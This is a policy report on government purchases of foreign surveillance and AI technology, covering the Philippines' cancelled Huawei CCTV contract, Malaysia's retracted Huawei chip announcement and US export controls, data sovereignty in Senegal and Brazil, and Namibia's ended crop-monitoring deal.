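The most worrying default would be software that sorts people by ethnicity. Weber cites a 2017 Chinese standard that calls for this in face recognition, and a Huawei document about testing an alarm that detects Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. But Weber found no evidence that Chinese companies had sold systems abroad for the purpose of identifying minorities.

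An auditor could check whether a supplier influences a buyer through default settings by comparing the settings on delivery with those in use a few years later and with the buyer's own rules. Neither Autonomía Digital nor Privacy International gives these settings for Ecuador or Uganda, and Ecuador's closed software makes an outside audit difficult. A buyer with clear rules can apparently refuse a default. Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras capable of face recognition, but French law does not generally allow its live use, and city officials say they leave the function off. Ecuador has new limits on keeping data, but it is not yet clear whether it can enforce them on software it does not control.

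### American, European and Israeli training

Weber calls training by surveillance companies common commercial practice, and some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with governments also include training. Weber objects to Chinese courses in particular because the companies that run them are so close to the Chinese state. Meiya Pico, a Chinese cybersecurity company, claims to have trained more than 50,000 police officers, mostly from developing countries.

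But Chinese training is not unique in being linked to a state, since the American National Security Agency trained Ethiopia's intelligence officers. If the newspaper's account of Uganda is right, the spyware was Israeli and the helpers were Chinese, so blaming only one of those countries would be incomplete. According to Autonomía Digital, Ecuador is now adding American and Israeli technology to its Chinese system, and whoever trains its officials to use that technology could influence them in the same ways.

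The clearest difference is in export law. The United States and the European Union have adopted controls on surveillance technology, including bans on sales to countries under arms embargoes, while Weber found no Chinese law that restricts sales to buyers who might use the technology for repression. Export controls mainly govern what a company may sell and to whom, and an approved sale can still come with a course that teaches nothing about warrants or deleting data. Weber lists only courses from Chinese providers, so readers cannot tell from the list whether American, European or Israeli instructors teach more restraint.

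## The Philippines and Malaysia: Chinese suppliers and American objections

The contracts in Nigeria, Mauritius, Kenya and Ecuador date from before 2018, when the United States stepped up its campaign to persuade other governments to avoid Huawei. Officials in the Philippines and Malaysia announced projects with Huawei equipment after that. The Philippine government cancelled its project before building the network, and the Malaysian government disowned the Malaysian project within two days.

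The Philippines has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951. Malaysia has no such treaty, but American companies are important investors in its chip factories and data centres.

### The Safe Philippines contract

The Philippine police had wanted a camera network under an earlier government but could not afford one, according to Interior Secretary Eduardo Año in BusinessMirror's *DILG chief defends surveillance system contract with Chinese firm*. Chinese credit offered a way to pay, and AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer’s credit* records that the government and China Eximbank signed a memorandum on financing in October 2016. The interior department submitted its feasibility study two months later, and the national planning agency approved the project in January 2018.

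The department chose its contractor from a list the Chinese embassy sent in July 2018, according to *P. S. Res. No. 187*, a senator's call for an inquiry (Recto, 2019). China's commerce ministry had recommended the three candidates: a consortium that included Huawei, the China International Telecommunication Construction Corporation (CITCC) and the China Machinery Engineering Corporation. CITCC won on 16 November and signed the contract three days later. The next day, Presidents Rodrigo Duterte and Xi Jinping watched officials exchange the signed copies.

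Año said his department had disqualified the other two bidders for not meeting its specifications, which left only one eligible offer. Huawei was still going to supply the equipment through CITCC, much as it had through Safaricom in Kenya.

The contract was worth $396.8 million, or about 20.3 billion pesos. It covered about 12,000 cameras in Metro Manila and Davao City, a national command centre, 18 city command centres and a backup data centre. The plans also included face and number-plate recognition, according to Inquirer News' *DILG exec urges next admin to pursue CCTV project* (2022).

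In July 2019 the government asked China Eximbank for $337.3 million, 85 percent of the price. The loan they signed in June 2021 was smaller, at $275.9 million, because only 16 of the 18 local governments had agreed to take part. The two missing were Makati, the main business district, and Davao, Duterte's home city. Like the Mauritian loan, this one had a 2 percent interest rate, a seven-year grace period and a 20-year maturity. AidData calculates that about 41 percent of the loan's value amounted to a gift, which would be roughly $114 million.

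The public could learn little about the deal while it was under discussion. In January 2019 a researcher asked the interior department for a description of the project, its cost, its timetable and how the department had chosen the supplier. In its reply on the government's freedom-of-information portal, the department refused to release any of this because disclosure might affect relations with China (FOI Philippines, 2019). BRI Monitor, a project that follows Chinese-funded infrastructure in Asia, found neither the feasibility study nor the bid documents online.

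### The senators' case and the department's answer

Opposition senator Leila de Lima asked for an inquiry into the CCTV project in December 2018, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *De Lima seeks Senate probe on P20-B CCTV network project* (2018). The next month the Senate added clauses to its version of the 2019 budget to block payment, as Inquirer News' *Senate blocks funds for China CCTV project* (2019) reports. One clause barred spending on public surveillance systems from suppliers considered a serious security risk or "involved in cases" of hacking or espionage. That wording could exclude a company that has only been accused. The clauses did not end the project, and the government included part of the project's cost in the proposed 2020 budget.

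Ralph Recto, the project's main critic in the Senate, based his objections largely on China's National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand their help. Recto also cited the arrest of a former Huawei sales director in Poland on spying charges, the arrest of Huawei's finance chief in Canada over sanctions on Iran, and a report that computers at the African Union's headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for years.

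The African Union allegation is the most relevant of these points because it concerns equipment inside a government building, though Huawei denies it. The Iran case has little to do with spying through cameras. The law could let Beijing demand Huawei's help, which is a reasonable concern when buying a police network for a capital city, but it does not show that Beijing has done so.

Año promised that the system would cut crime by 15 percent and improve police response times by 25 percent, but did not explain how the department arrived at either figure. On security, he said the department would install its own firewalls, the system would hold no classified data, and "there will be no Chinese technician, all Filipino." The National Security Adviser had also certified that the contractor posed no security issue.

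This answers only part of the objection. A firewall keeps outsiders out of a network but offers much less protection against a fault or hidden access in the equipment itself. Unclassified video can be sensitive, since cameras with face and number-plate recognition could show where ministers and army officers go each day. The certificate concerned CITCC and may not have covered Huawei's equipment. Año's promise to use only Filipino staff was a real safeguard if the department could keep it, but Ecuador's experience suggests that closed software is hard to maintain without the supplier.

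### Why the project ended

In May 2022 Epimaco Densing, an undersecretary at the interior department, announced that the department had dropped the project. He blamed late funding, saying that the loan agreement came only in 2021, too late for Duterte's government to carry out the work (Tupas, 2022, *DILG scraps P20 billion Safe Philippine project*). Part of the delay arose in Manila, where the planning agency required a radio frequency permit and signed agreements with the local governments, and did not certify until August 2020 that the department had met these conditions.

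Densing also said that the security concerns had been dealt with, and he "highly" recommended the project to the next government, with a new round of bidding. He probably would not have done so if the department had come to see Huawei as a threat. He did not mention American pressure, but it may still have been a factor.

DEPDev's *Annex 3-B Financial Performance of Ongoing NG Project Loans* (2023), a government loan table, shows that the loan took effect in August 2021 and closed on 21 July 2022, three weeks after Ferdinand Marcos Jr. became president. Its status is "cancelled" and the remaining commitment is zero, so the government apparently never drew on it. The table gives no reason why the loan went unused after it took effect. The Senate's objections may have made it harder to find the Philippine share of the price, but none of the officials said this.

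Other Chinese loans to the Philippines stalled at about the same time. In May 2022, the finance department told China Eximbank to treat several rail loan applications as withdrawn if the bank did not act on them that month, according to Inquirer News' *PH scraps China loan deals for Duterte rail projects*. The Chinese embassy responded to criticism by saying that 17 projects were complete, but a planning agency document on flagship projects listed only two donated bridges and one irrigation project as finished, according to Radio Free Asia's *Duterte aide*. The embassy may have counted smaller projects, but Chinese finance was less dependable than the ceremony with Xi had suggested.

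The Marcos government later bought a different system. In September 2025 the interior department (DILG) launched Unified 911, a 1.4 billion peso emergency call service that uses technology from the American company NGA 911, according to BusinessWorld (2026). The Philippine telephone company PLDT hosts it on its own cloud. DILG's *Unified 911 reaches millions of Filipinos* reports that the service had handled more than 12.78 million calls.

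Unified 911 cost about 7 percent of the Safe Philippines price, but it is mainly a call system and does not include thousands of new cameras. PLDT Enterprise's *PLDT, DILG, and BFP fire up modernized emergency response system* says the system will connect to cameras that national and local agencies already have. That would restore some of the surveillance in the original plan, regardless of who made the cameras.

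### Malaysia's announcement and retraction

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". According to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*, she said it ran on eight of Huawei's Ascend chips, an alternative to the American company Nvidia's AI chips. The Malaysian company Skyvast operated the service, which hosted an open-weight language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Teo's prepared remarks, Malaysia would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026.

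David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, responded on X the next day: "As I've been warning, the full Chinese stack is here." Teo's office retracted her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025).

On 21 May the trade ministry said that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the initiative. It added that any such project would need legal and reputational checks, and that Malaysia would comply with applicable export controls. The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025) also reports Huawei's statement that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none. Huawei's statement is hard to reconcile with the eight chips in Teo's speech, unless Skyvast borrowed them or got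 them from another seller.

Malaysia may therefore have had no purchase to cancel. The government withdrew its political support for a private company's project, and with it the suggestion that the state would buy many Ascend chips.

### How American export controls reach a buyer

American export law still applies to a product after it leaves the United States, and it can also cover foreign products made with American technology. It therefore affects data centres in Malaysia.

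| American rule | What it restricts | Effect on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Shipping the most advanced chips to certain countries | The chips may not arrive, or may come with conditions on who uses them |
| Re-export rules | Sending the chips on to another country | The buyer cannot freely resell them |
| Controls on AI training | Supplying chips that will train models for Chinese companies | The buyer may have to turn away Chinese customers |
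| General Prohibition 10 | Buying, using or servicing items made in breach of American rules | The buyer risks penalties for using Chinese AI chips |

The American seller usually applies for the licence but needs information from the buyer. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that a buyer's unwillingness to provide it may count as a warning sign. The controls on training matter especially to companies that rent out computing power. The Commerce Department has cautioned that these controls may apply when a data centre trains models for a company headquartered in China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*.

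The rule on Chinese chips is the least obvious, because Huawei's chips are not American exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its reasoning six days before Teo's speech, in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025):

1. Chinese companies probably designed advanced AI chips with American software, or had them made on equipment that depends on American technology.
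2. They therefore probably needed American licences to send the designs to the factory and to receive the finished chips.
3. If they had no licences, the chips broke American law before anyone bought them.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item while knowing of such a violation.

The guidance names three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warns people "in the United States and abroad" of fines, prison or loss of export privileges. A buyer of the chips is supposed to confirm with the supplier that the American licences exist. Huawei is unlikely to have them, so this advice is close to a warning not to buy.

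The knowledge requirement would normally protect a buyer who did not know how a chip was made, but it no longer does. Peter Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and that BIS created this awareness by publishing the guidance. BIS had used the same method in 2022 against aircraft flown to Russia.

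BIS first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. It removed those words after China protested, but the revised text still covers users abroad. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* interprets it as a ban on use by foreigners as well as Americans. Lichtenbaum is less sure how far the rule extends. Officials told companies that even supplying another part for a server with an Ascend chip could violate the rule, and he finds the legal basis for that unclear.

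An American court would struggle to punish a Malaysian ministry for using Ascend chips in Malaysia. Losing export privileges is a more practical threat, because it could cut a data centre off from Nvidia. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and much of it depends on American chips.

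None of this obliged the Malaysian government to disown Teo's announcement. Sacks's post had no legal force. The quick retraction and the trade ministry's reference to export controls suggest that officials feared trouble with Washington, but the government never confirmed this.

### Malaysia writes its own chip controls

American officials had also pressed Malaysia to stop traders from sending Nvidia chips on to China. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly hiding who the final customer was for servers that may have contained such chips. Malaysian officials were looking into the same matter.

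On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) announced that exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, now required a permit. In *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the ministry describes the rule as a way to close gaps in regulation. It also tells companies to respect international obligations to avoid "secondary sanctions", which are penalties for dealing with a sanctioned party.

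The legal directive differs from the announcement. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2025) says the directive's plain wording requires 30 days' notice only if the exporter knows or suspects that the chips may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. A trader who expects a Chinese company to use them for an ordinary chatbot might therefore owe no notice. But the directive covers advanced chips from any country, so it could also apply to exports of Huawei's chips. A company that deliberately breaks it faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, and an individual who does so faces up to 10 years in prison.

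The directive does not cover bringing chips into Malaysia or using them there. A ministry could therefore still buy Ascend chips, and a data centre could still rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese customer, without breaking this law.

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, gave Malaysia some credit for the crackdown but urged the Commerce Department to help Malaysian officials check new data centre companies for Chinese involvement, and to work with manufacturers on software that prevents smuggling (Cotton, 2025). His letter also mentions features that verify a chip's location. A buyer might reasonably ask the same questions about these features as Recto asked about Huawei's cameras. An openly announced location check is less worrying than hidden access, but it would still let a foreign company monitor equipment inside Malaysia.

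### The licence rule of November 2026

In May 2025 the Trump administration was abandoning a Biden-era rule that capped chip sales to many countries, including Malaysia, and required licences for them. Sacks wanted American hardware to spread before Huawei could catch up, and the later American programme to promote AI exports is based on the same idea. Sacks cited Teo's speech as a reason for dropping the rule, according to Fortune (2025).

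Eighteen months later, in November 2026, Washington tightened its controls again with a rule that requires companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for American licences for the most advanced chips. The rule also restricts exports to overseas data centres where Chinese companies could train AI models, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. If Sacks was right that scarce American chips drive buyers to Huawei, the rule could help Huawei.

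Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centres wanting American chips must comply, and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once it had the official details. He asked Washington to explain the licences and the rules on serving outside customers (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day a deputy minister announced a review of chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

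On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia lacked proper records of who owned the chips, and he asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The admission was awkward, coming 17 months after the permit system began, but not surprising, since the permits cover chips leaving the country.

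The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described a separate American condition on chips made in Malaysia. He was ready to accept that American companies could export their Malaysian-made chips only to the United States, but he would not accept limits on companies from China or elsewhere that want to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. Anwar said he had told Trump this in person at a recent summit in Manila.

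Malaysia is also negotiating tariffs with the United States. A trade pact between the two countries was still unratified in June 2026, so any promises about technology in it were probably not yet binding (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). In late November Johari said the talks would run into early 2027 and that he wanted to keep the overall tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 percent or less (Free Malaysia Today, *Kadar tarif*, 2026). Washington can therefore use the talks to put pressure on Malaysia over chips without changing US export law, although neither minister said that Washington had tied the tariff to chips.

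### How good the Chinese and American reasons are

The American case against smuggling is fairly strong. The United States restricts chip sales to China, so it has an obvious interest in stopping its chips from getting there through Malaysia, and Malaysian ministers accept that this happens or could happen. The case against Ascend chips is weaker, because it rests on what BIS thinks probably happened in Chinese factories, and the guidance gives no evidence about any particular batch. The guidance also serves a commercial purpose. Lichtenbaum writes that BIS aims to deter companies from using Chinese chips instead of American-designed ones.

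The Chinese government responded to the guidance by threatening "resolute measures" to defend its rights and interests, according to HelloKit's *China Slams U.S. Global Ban on Advanced Chinese Computing Chips*. China has reason to object when a foreign government claims legal authority over the use of Chinese products worldwide. But Beijing also restricts buyers' choices when it finances a project, as the all-Chinese shortlist for Safe Philippines shows.

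The United States, like China, has laws that give its authorities access to data held by companies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can obtain court orders for data that American companies hold abroad. The companies can challenge these orders before independent judges, an important difference from China, but a foreign government would still be relying on American courts to protect its files.

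### What decided the choices

In the Philippines, price and credit seem to have mattered most at the start. Año said that cost had stopped earlier plans, and the government could borrow at 2 percent only if it bought from a Chinese company. Good relations with Beijing probably mattered too, since the interior department was unwilling to publish basic facts that might disturb them. The alliance with the United States did not prevent the contract. It may have influenced the later choice of an American company for the emergency line, but that was a different product.

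Malaysia's ministers want to keep both American and Chinese suppliers. Anwar told parliament that "we have no other choice" but to work with American companies if the country's chip industry is to advance, and defended Chinese investment in the same answer. A government that buys from both sides can compare prices, is less exposed if one supplier leaves, and gains some bargaining power. Sacks treated a speech about Huawei chips as a reason to sell Malaysia more American ones, even though the Malaysian government had not bought any from Huawei.

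The strategy becomes harder when one supplier's government penalises the use of the other's products. A data centre that runs both Nvidia and Ascend chips risks losing access to Nvidia's, and Lichtenbaum advises American companies to find out whether their customers use Chinese AI chips. Malaysia could try to keep the two apart by having different companies operate them, but a ministry would then have to pay for two sets of equipment and find engineers who know both.

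## Senegal and Brazil: government data stored at home by foreign suppliers

Senegal and Brazil, like Malaysia, buy from Chinese and American companies. Both governments want to store their data within their own borders, using foreign technology. This choice affects AI because a ministry needs tax, health and identity records to use AI for more than simple tasks such as drafting letters.

### Senegal: an order that agencies were slow to follow

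On 22 June 2021 President Macky Sall opened a national data centre at Diamniadio, a new town near Dakar. Huawei had built it with Chinese state finance. Sall told the government and all state bodies to host their data and platforms there, Financial Afrik (2021) reported. They were also to move data there quickly if it was held abroad or in substandard server rooms at home. In *Cheikh Bakhoum*, an interview by Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, the head of the state company that runs the centre quotes Sall as saying that it would "definitively resolve the issue of its digital sovereignty".

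The price of Senegal's data centre is uncertain. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan* records that in February 2018 Senegal signed for a loan of 1.05 billion yuan (about $160 million in 2023 dollars) and a grant of 200 million yuan. The money paid for a wider programme that included the data centre, an undersea cable, public wifi and a safe city system. AidData cites $83.3 million for the data centre alone, while Georgetown University gives $18.2 million, which may leave out some of the equipment. A Boston University database also lists a $148 million Chinese loan in 2021 for "restructuring" the centre, but AidData has not confirmed that loan.

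AidData assumes the bank's usual terms for this kind of loan: 2 percent interest, a five-year grace period and a 20-year maturity. On those terms, Senegal would have begun repaying in 2023 and would finish in 2038. Neither AidData nor Bakhoum gives the terms of Huawei's contract.

Bakhoum's company, Sénégal Numérique, operates the centre. He says all the engineers who run it are Senegalese, and the state also buys from American companies, including Microsoft for its messaging system. Bakhoum led the project, so he had reason to praise it, but his claim about the engineers is fairly easy to check.

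According to MFWA, a West African press freedom group, agencies did not move their data as required until Fana Cissé, a journalist with an MFWA fellowship, exposed the problem. allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reports that Alioune Bèye, a member of parliament, complained in August 2026 that foreign companies still handled sensitive data such as blood groups, and that foreigners managed the national identity cards.

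In September the prime minister presented a "sovereign cloud" for sensitive state data as one of his main digital projects. He also said no project would start until its studies were complete and its funding secure, according to Senego's *Cloud souverain et IA* (2026). So the Diamniadio centre does not seem to hold everything Sall wanted there, five years after his order.

The government is also talking to American suppliers. It has signed a memorandum of understanding with Google for a sovereign cloud, according to SenePlus' *LE SÉNÉGAL SIGNE UN PROTOCOLE D’ACCORD AVEC GOOGLE*. In September 2026 the American company Cybastion announced a $300 million investment in Senegal's digital sector, allAfrica reports.

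Diamniadio also has a technology park with a separate data centre, which the African Development Bank has helped finance. In November 2026 the bank called the park "unfinished and not operational", more than ten years after the start of a project planned to take five. Seneweb's *Diamniadio : la BAD fâchée par le projet de Parc des technologies numériques* (2026) reports that the bank could not confirm that any computing equipment for that data centre had arrived. The Chinese-financed building in Senegal, which had a single contractor, was finished.

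### Brazil: foreign clouds in state data centres

Brazil started with a rule that, since October 2023, has required federal bodies to keep legally restricted information, such as tax, bank, police and court secrets, in a "government cloud" that only public bodies or state companies may manage. A body's digital governance committee can make exceptions, according to *Desafios Estruturais da Nuvem de Governo para a Autonomia Tecnológica* (Viana and Albuquerque, 2026).

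Two state companies run Brazil's government cloud: Serpro, which processes federal data, and Dataprev, which processes social security data. They buy private versions of foreign companies' clouds and install them in their own data centres. *Soberania de Dados e LGPD em Contratações Públicas de Nuvem* (Barros Junior and Albuquerque, 2026) reports that Serpro has a ten-year contract with Google and also uses technology from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle, while Dataprev has agreements with Oracle, Huawei and AWS. A Serpro timeline shows that its government cloud started operating in 2025 with technology from Huawei as well as Google.

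Serpro plans to invest 700 million reais in the project. By comparison, the federal government spent 9 billion reais on cloud computing between January 2023 and June 2025, so most of that spending probably went to services outside the government cloud.

Serpro did not need a supplier's loan, so it was free to buy from several companies. When it began reselling commercial cloud services in 2020, it signed first with AWS and then with Huawei. Serpro said at the time that the law required a public call and equal opportunities for every qualifying company operating in Brazil. Brazil may also have political reasons to use a mix of suppliers. IFP, an American think tank, counts it among the countries with strong reasons to avoid depending on either Washington or Beijing.

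Brazil also wrote some of the safeguards itself. Since 2021 it has barred cloud suppliers from using federal bodies' information to improve their AI, and the government's 2023 template for cloud contracts repeats the ban. A 2025 instruction lets agencies put classified information in a cloud for the first time, but only in Brazilian data centres, with no backups abroad and with security clearance for all staff. The agency alone must manage the encryption keys. Top-secret information must stay out of the cloud.

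Much other government data remains outside the government cloud. The education ministry moved its university admissions system to Microsoft's cloud because its own data centre cost too much. The system records students' grades, family income, race and disabilities. Viana and Albuquerque do not list school or health data among the kinds of information covered by secrecy rules, although other laws may restrict access to it.

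### Five parts of data sovereignty

When a government says it has data sovereignty, it may mean only that the servers are in its territory. An auditor could check five things separately.

**Where the data sits.** This includes backups, and the error reports that engineers send to the manufacturer, which can contain pieces of real files.

Encryption scrambles stored files so that only someone with the key can read them. If the supplier keeps the key, it can read the files. But a computer normally has to unscramble data to work on it, so someone with full control of a running server may be able to read the data without the key.

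**Who can log in for maintenance**

Local engineers may do the daily work but still call the manufacturer when something breaks. They also install the manufacturer's updates, usually without being able to inspect the code.

Courts in the country where the servers are located can order disclosure of the data on them, but a foreign supplier must also obey the courts and agencies of its own country.

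For a buyer that wants to leave its supplier, copying the files is easier than keeping them usable. Diamniadio opened with a capacity of 1,000 terabytes, and copying that much data over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take just over nine days. Rebuilding the programs that use the files, and the permissions that control who may open them, could take years if they were written for one supplier's platform.

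| | Senegal | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Diamniadio, for the agencies that have moved | State companies' data centres in Brazil, for restricted data |
| Keys | Unknown | The state companies, by their own account |
| Maintenance | Senegalese engineers run the centre; Huawei's access for repairs is unknown | Only state company staff, by their own account |
| Courts | Senegal's; China could press Huawei, and American courts could order Microsoft to disclose data | Brazil's; American courts could order Google, AWS or Oracle to disclose data, and China could press Huawei |
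| Leaving | Exit terms unknown | Several suppliers, but their closed platforms make moving costly |

Brazil does better on this list, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that run the system, and an independent test would be more convincing. Serpro says it strictly controls who can reach the data, even on its partners' equipment. Barros Junior and Albuquerque report that the state companies also claim that only they manage the keys and that the system has no connection to foreign public clouds. If those claims are true, a Google engineer in California cannot simply log in.

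Brazil's weakest point is its ability to switch suppliers. Viana and Albuquerque note that foreign suppliers set the licences, the support and the timing of updates. In 2026 Brazil's federal audit court examined another public body's cloud system and found that it depended on one supplier and had no robust way to move to another. The president's office (Presidência da República) faces a smaller version of the problem. Its planning papers for a 2026 purchase of Serpro's cloud services include a target of buying or renewing all its Oracle cloud credits, which can't be used with another supplier.

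Training can add to this dependence. Along with new equipment, Serpro received courses and professional certificates in cloud design, security and machine learning. The training helps Brazilian staff run the system without foreign engineers, but specialists in one company's platform also have a reason to prefer it in the next purchase.

### How foreign law can reach data stored at home

Orders under the American CLOUD Act cover data in a company's "possession, custody or control", wherever the server is. In a criminal case the process is roughly this:

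1. Investigators ask an American court for an order against a company under American jurisdiction, such as Google.
2. The company checks whether it can get at the data.
3. If it can, it must hand the data over or challenge the order in court.

The second step matters most for Brazil. If only Serpro has the keys and logins, Google can answer that it has nothing to hand over, but that answer is much weaker if Google can log in to make repairs.

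Barros Junior and Albuquerque write that state operation reduces this risk, but also that the Act can compel an American supplier even when the customer has bought a sovereign cloud. Both can be true because "sovereign cloud" is a sales term for very different arrangements. Barros Junior and Albuquerque also cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs American spying on foreigners. Orders under that law are usually secret, so the Brazilian government might never learn of one.

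The Philippine senator's case against Huawei rests on China's National Intelligence Law. Under that law, an agency in Beijing could tell Huawei's headquarters to help, and headquarters could instruct its staff or use any remote access it had. In testimony to a commission that advises the American Congress, Cory (2026) calls China's system for state access to data the "least constrained" in the world. Congress had its own reasons to invite a critic of China, but Huawei, unlike Google, cannot contest a government order before independent judges.

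If Huawei has no keys or logins at Diamniadio, a Chinese agency would need a hidden flaw in the equipment or a tampered update to get the data. That is possible but harder, and Huawei could lose customers across Africa if it were discovered. Huawei was working on 25 projects there in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management*. There is no public evidence that China or the United States has taken data from state data centres in Senegal or Brazil.

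### What suppliers offer in reply

Google, AWS and Huawei all publish guides on how their clouds can comply with Brazil's data protection law. These help with Brazilian regulators, but following them does not release a company from an order by its own government. A much better safeguard against such orders is for the supplier to install the equipment in the customer's building and give up access to it, as Serpro says its suppliers have done, because the supplier then has less to hand over.

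Huawei now presents local storage as a mark of trustworthy AI. At a conference for government customers in Johannesburg in July, one of its regional vice-presidents said that trusted AI means "data localisation, end-to-end security and deep local partnerships", according to Huawei (2026). This offer suits Huawei, which many Western governments distrust, because it can promise that data will never leave the country and customers can check where the data centre is. The vice-president did not mention the harder questions of who holds the encryption keys, who does the repairs and how a customer can change supplier, although "end-to-end security" might cover some of them.

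Buying from a local company does not necessarily keep government data in the country. AfricaNewsAnalysis' *African governments become customers for local AI* (2026) reports that African governments are turning to domestic developers to keep sensitive data under local control, but that many of these developers adapt existing AI models instead of building their own. If such a product sends each question to a model hosted abroad, the data in the question still leaves the country.

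### Whom local storage protects

Storing data at home gives citizens some protection from foreign governments if the foreign supplier has no keys or logins, but it does not stop criminals. In an opinion piece on allAfrica, Idy Demba Thiam counts four major cyber incidents between October 2025 and May 2026, at Senegal's tax office, its treasury, the agency that keeps the identity files and Sénégal Numérique itself. The identity agency's director admitted an intrusion but said that the identity and voter files were safe, according to Leral.net's *Cyberattaque à la DAF* (2026).

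None of these accounts makes clear whether the attackers reached systems at Diamniadio. Putting all state data in one place would make a successful attack more damaging, but one well-run centre can be safer than dozens of neglected server rooms. In a survey that Serpro cites, 69 percent of Brazilian public bodies' data centres had inadequate disaster recovery. Serpro has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells an alternative to those centres, but the figure is believable.

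It is harder to judge how storing data at home affects a government's power over its citizens. The tax office can read tax records wherever the server is, so moving them home does not by itself give the state new information. But police who want a file from a company abroad may have to go through the authorities there, and the company can refuse. When a state company holds the file, its managers answer to the same government as the police.

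Central storage also makes it easier to combine records. In Senegal, one loan paid for both the data centre and the safe city system. At the Johannesburg conference, a Huawei engineer urged governments to merge information from cameras, sensors, networks and databases into one public safety system. Police could use such a system to find a kidnapper, or to list everyone who attended a protest and look up where they work. No published evidence shows that officials in Senegal or Brazil have used their new data centres in this way.

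Combining records can also help people in ways that a strict ban on linking data would prevent. During the pandemic, Togo's government used mobile phone records and satellite data to find poor households that its welfare records had missed, and sent monthly payments of about $20 to 154,238 people.

The law therefore matters more to citizens than the location of the server. Senegal has had a data protection law since 2008. In August 2026 its parliament passed a law on protecting critical information systems, according to Bassene's *Cyberattaques au Sénégal*. The new law requires regular audits and incident reports, which help against hackers but do not limit what officials may look up. Brazil's data protection law gives people rights against public bodies, but it exempts data that the state uses only for public security, defence or criminal investigations, where citizens would most want protection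 from the state.

The best-known research on data safety in Chinese-financed AI projects also highlights the role of the buyer's own government. *China's AI Exports* (Bouey, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a report by RAND and AidData, combines a database of projects with interviews and an analysis of social media. According to a summary of the results, *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China's AI exports* (Solomon, 2023), most of the countries that received these projects had no robust data protection law at the end of 2017. But countries that did have one received a much larger share of China's AI projects than of its other projects. The researchers suggest that countries with more experience of AI are more likely both to pass such laws and to buy AI from China and elsewhere.

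This counts against the idea that Chinese lenders seek out countries with weak laws for AI projects. It is little help in judging whether the data was safe, because a country with a good law can still have a badly run data centre, and because the projects all predate Senegal's 2018 loan.

Officials and medical staff in the buying countries liked the AI systems, but the public was more negative. People worried that their governments could not use AI well and keep the data safe. The researchers recommend that governments publish their rules for buying AI and the results of each project, and that regulators write data safety rules and make sure agencies follow them. Senegal could start by publishing what the Diamniadio centre cost, who holds the keys and when Huawei may log in.

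## Namibia, Kenya and South Africa: purchases tested by procurement and privacy law

In 2026, technology deals in three African countries faced legal objections, each at a different stage. Namibia cancelled an American crop-monitoring contract seven weeks after entering into it. Opponents went to court to challenge a health agreement between Kenya and the United States. South Africa's privacy regulator objected to face recognition on police cameras while the state was still looking for a supplier.

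### Namibia: a contract that lasted seven weeks

On 30 June 2026 Namibia's agriculture ministry reached an agreement with 6th Grain, an American company that analyses satellite images of farmland. The Brief's *US agritech firm wins N$39.5m AI-powered crop monitoring contract in Namibia* (2026) puts the price at 39.5 million Namibian dollars, or $2.4 million. The company's AI models would have mapped staple crops such as maize and millet from the images and helped the ministry plan. 6th Grain also promised to hand over its software and models and to train officials to run and extend the system. "American companies compete, and American innovation wins," the American embassy said when it welcomed the deal in July.

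The ministry announced on 19 August that it had ended the agreement, according to Xinhua's *Namibia terminates U.S. agritech deal over legal, procedural concerns* (2026). A review had found that the agreement "did not meet the requisite legal and procedural requirements" for government contracts. In the explanation reported in Namib Times' *Government Terminates Agreement with 6th Grain Corporation* (2026), the ministry does not say which steps were missing or mention data.

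Namibian law requires a central procurement board, rather than the ministry concerned, to handle purchases above a set value. The agriculture ministry cited a threshold of N$25 million when it defended some fertiliser contracts, according to Namibian Sun's *Agriculture ministry defends N$143m fertiliser payments*. The ministry's 6th Grain contract was far above that, although the threshold may differ for services.

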